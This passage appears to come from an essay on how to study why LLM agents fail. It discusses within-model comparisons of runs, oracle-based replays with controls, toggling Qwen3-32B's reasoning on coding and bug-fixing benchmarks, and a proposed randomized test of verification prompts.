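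The length of failed episodes can differ widely between models. On the hard tasks in *ScienceIDE* (2026), a benchmark built from scientific software, a Qwen model used up its budget in 37.3% of attempts and spent an average of 48.5 minutes on each failure. A Claude Haiku model never ran out of budget and averaged 7.7 minutes per failure. A reasoning pattern that accompanies giving up early would therefore look like a cause of failure in the Claude Haiku model but be unrelated to failure in the Qwen model.

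The effect of newer models is harder to remove. Comparing models released in the same few months would help, but companies also train their models to write differently, so differences in style would still be mixed up with differences in skill. It is better to compare runs of the same model.

### Comparing runs of one model on one task

The same LLM agent often both succeeds and fails at the same task, so it is fairly easy to compare successful and failed runs while holding skill and difficulty constant. In ScienceIDE, 28.0% of model-task pairs had both a success and a failure within the first three attempts. The comparison excludes the other 72% of pairs, so its result applies only to tasks near the limit of what the agent can do.

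*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) has an LLM make this kind of comparison. The LLM is prompted to identify where successful and failed runs of a task diverged, in both actions and reasoning, and what the agent should do differently next time. The resulting advice is still a guess about what caused the difference in outcome. An evaluator could test the advice by giving it to the agent in a randomly chosen half of its new attempts.

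Another approach is to replay a failed episode with one action changed. *AgenTracer* (2025) replaces an action with a correct one from an oracle and reruns all the later steps. If the episode now succeeds, the original action may have caused the failure. But an agent that fails once may succeed on a second try with no help, so the test also needs unchanged replays from the same point as a control. If those succeed 40% of the time, a single success after the change is weak evidence that the original action was the cause.

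A fair oracle would choose the best query or answer given only the replies that the agent had received. In Find the Impostors, an oracle that knew the secret would name the impostors on the first turn, so every failure would appear to begin there.

### Switching reasoning on and off

Huang and colleagues ran the cleanest of these experiments on reasoning as a whole. The open-weight model Qwen3-32B has a switch that turns its reasoning on or off without changing the model. They ran it five times in each setting on two sets of programming problems and one set of real bugs:

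| Tasks | Reasoning off | Reasoning on | Runs with a significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval Pro (164 problems) | 71.1% | 76.5% | 2 of 5 |
| MBPP Pro (374 problems) | 68.1% | 69.5% | 0 of 5 |
| BugsInPy (328 bugs) | 3.5% | 7.9% | 4 of 5 |

Turning on reasoning more than doubled the number of bugs Qwen3-32B fixed, though it still fixed few. On MBPP Pro, reasoning brought no clear benefit, even though the model wrote a median of more than 2,000 tokens of it per problem. Comparing different models would have made the effect of reasoning harder to judge, because two other reasoning models scored lower on MBPP Pro than Qwen3-32B did with reasoning off, and models with longer traces weren't reliably more accurate.

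The switch changes every pattern at once, so it can't show whether planning or verification brought the benefit. Huang and colleagues came closer to separating them by cutting short stored traces from four reasoning models and having Qwen3-32B, with reasoning off, write a solution from what was left. Giving it only the first half of each trace, rather than the full trace, caused no significant drop in correct solutions for any of the four models. Much of the later checking and revising may therefore have been unnecessary. But the test could easily have missed a small loss, because the researchers set a strict threshold to avoid false positives across 180 comparisons. The tasks also called for a single answer, whereas an agent in an interactive task may need to recheck its reasoning after every new reply.

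The experiments on particular abilities described earlier had mixed results. In CapaBench, using a stronger model in the reflection module made almost no difference on operating-system tasks, but giving GPT-4.1 an organised record of the map greatly improved its results on Park and colleagues' grid tasks. The second result is much better evidence that poor state tracking causes failures than a count of failures labelled "state tracking collapse", because success rose when the researchers supplied the missing record.

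MTR-Bench's claim about verification would be easy to test in the same way. In a random half of the Find the Impostors episodes, the monitor could prompt the agent, just before it submits an answer, to compare that answer with every reply so far. In the other half, the prompt could call for something equally long but unrelated, such as a restatement of the rules, so that extra text alone couldn't explain a difference. Detecting a rise in success from 50% to 60% would take about 390 episodes in each half. The benchmark has only 30 instances per level, but its generator can produce more.

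The requested check would catch an answer that contradicts the feedback, but it wouldn't have helped the agent in the six-player episode, whose guess fitted every reply. Whether verification helps therefore depends on what the agent checks, so an experiment should report the effect of each kind of check separately.
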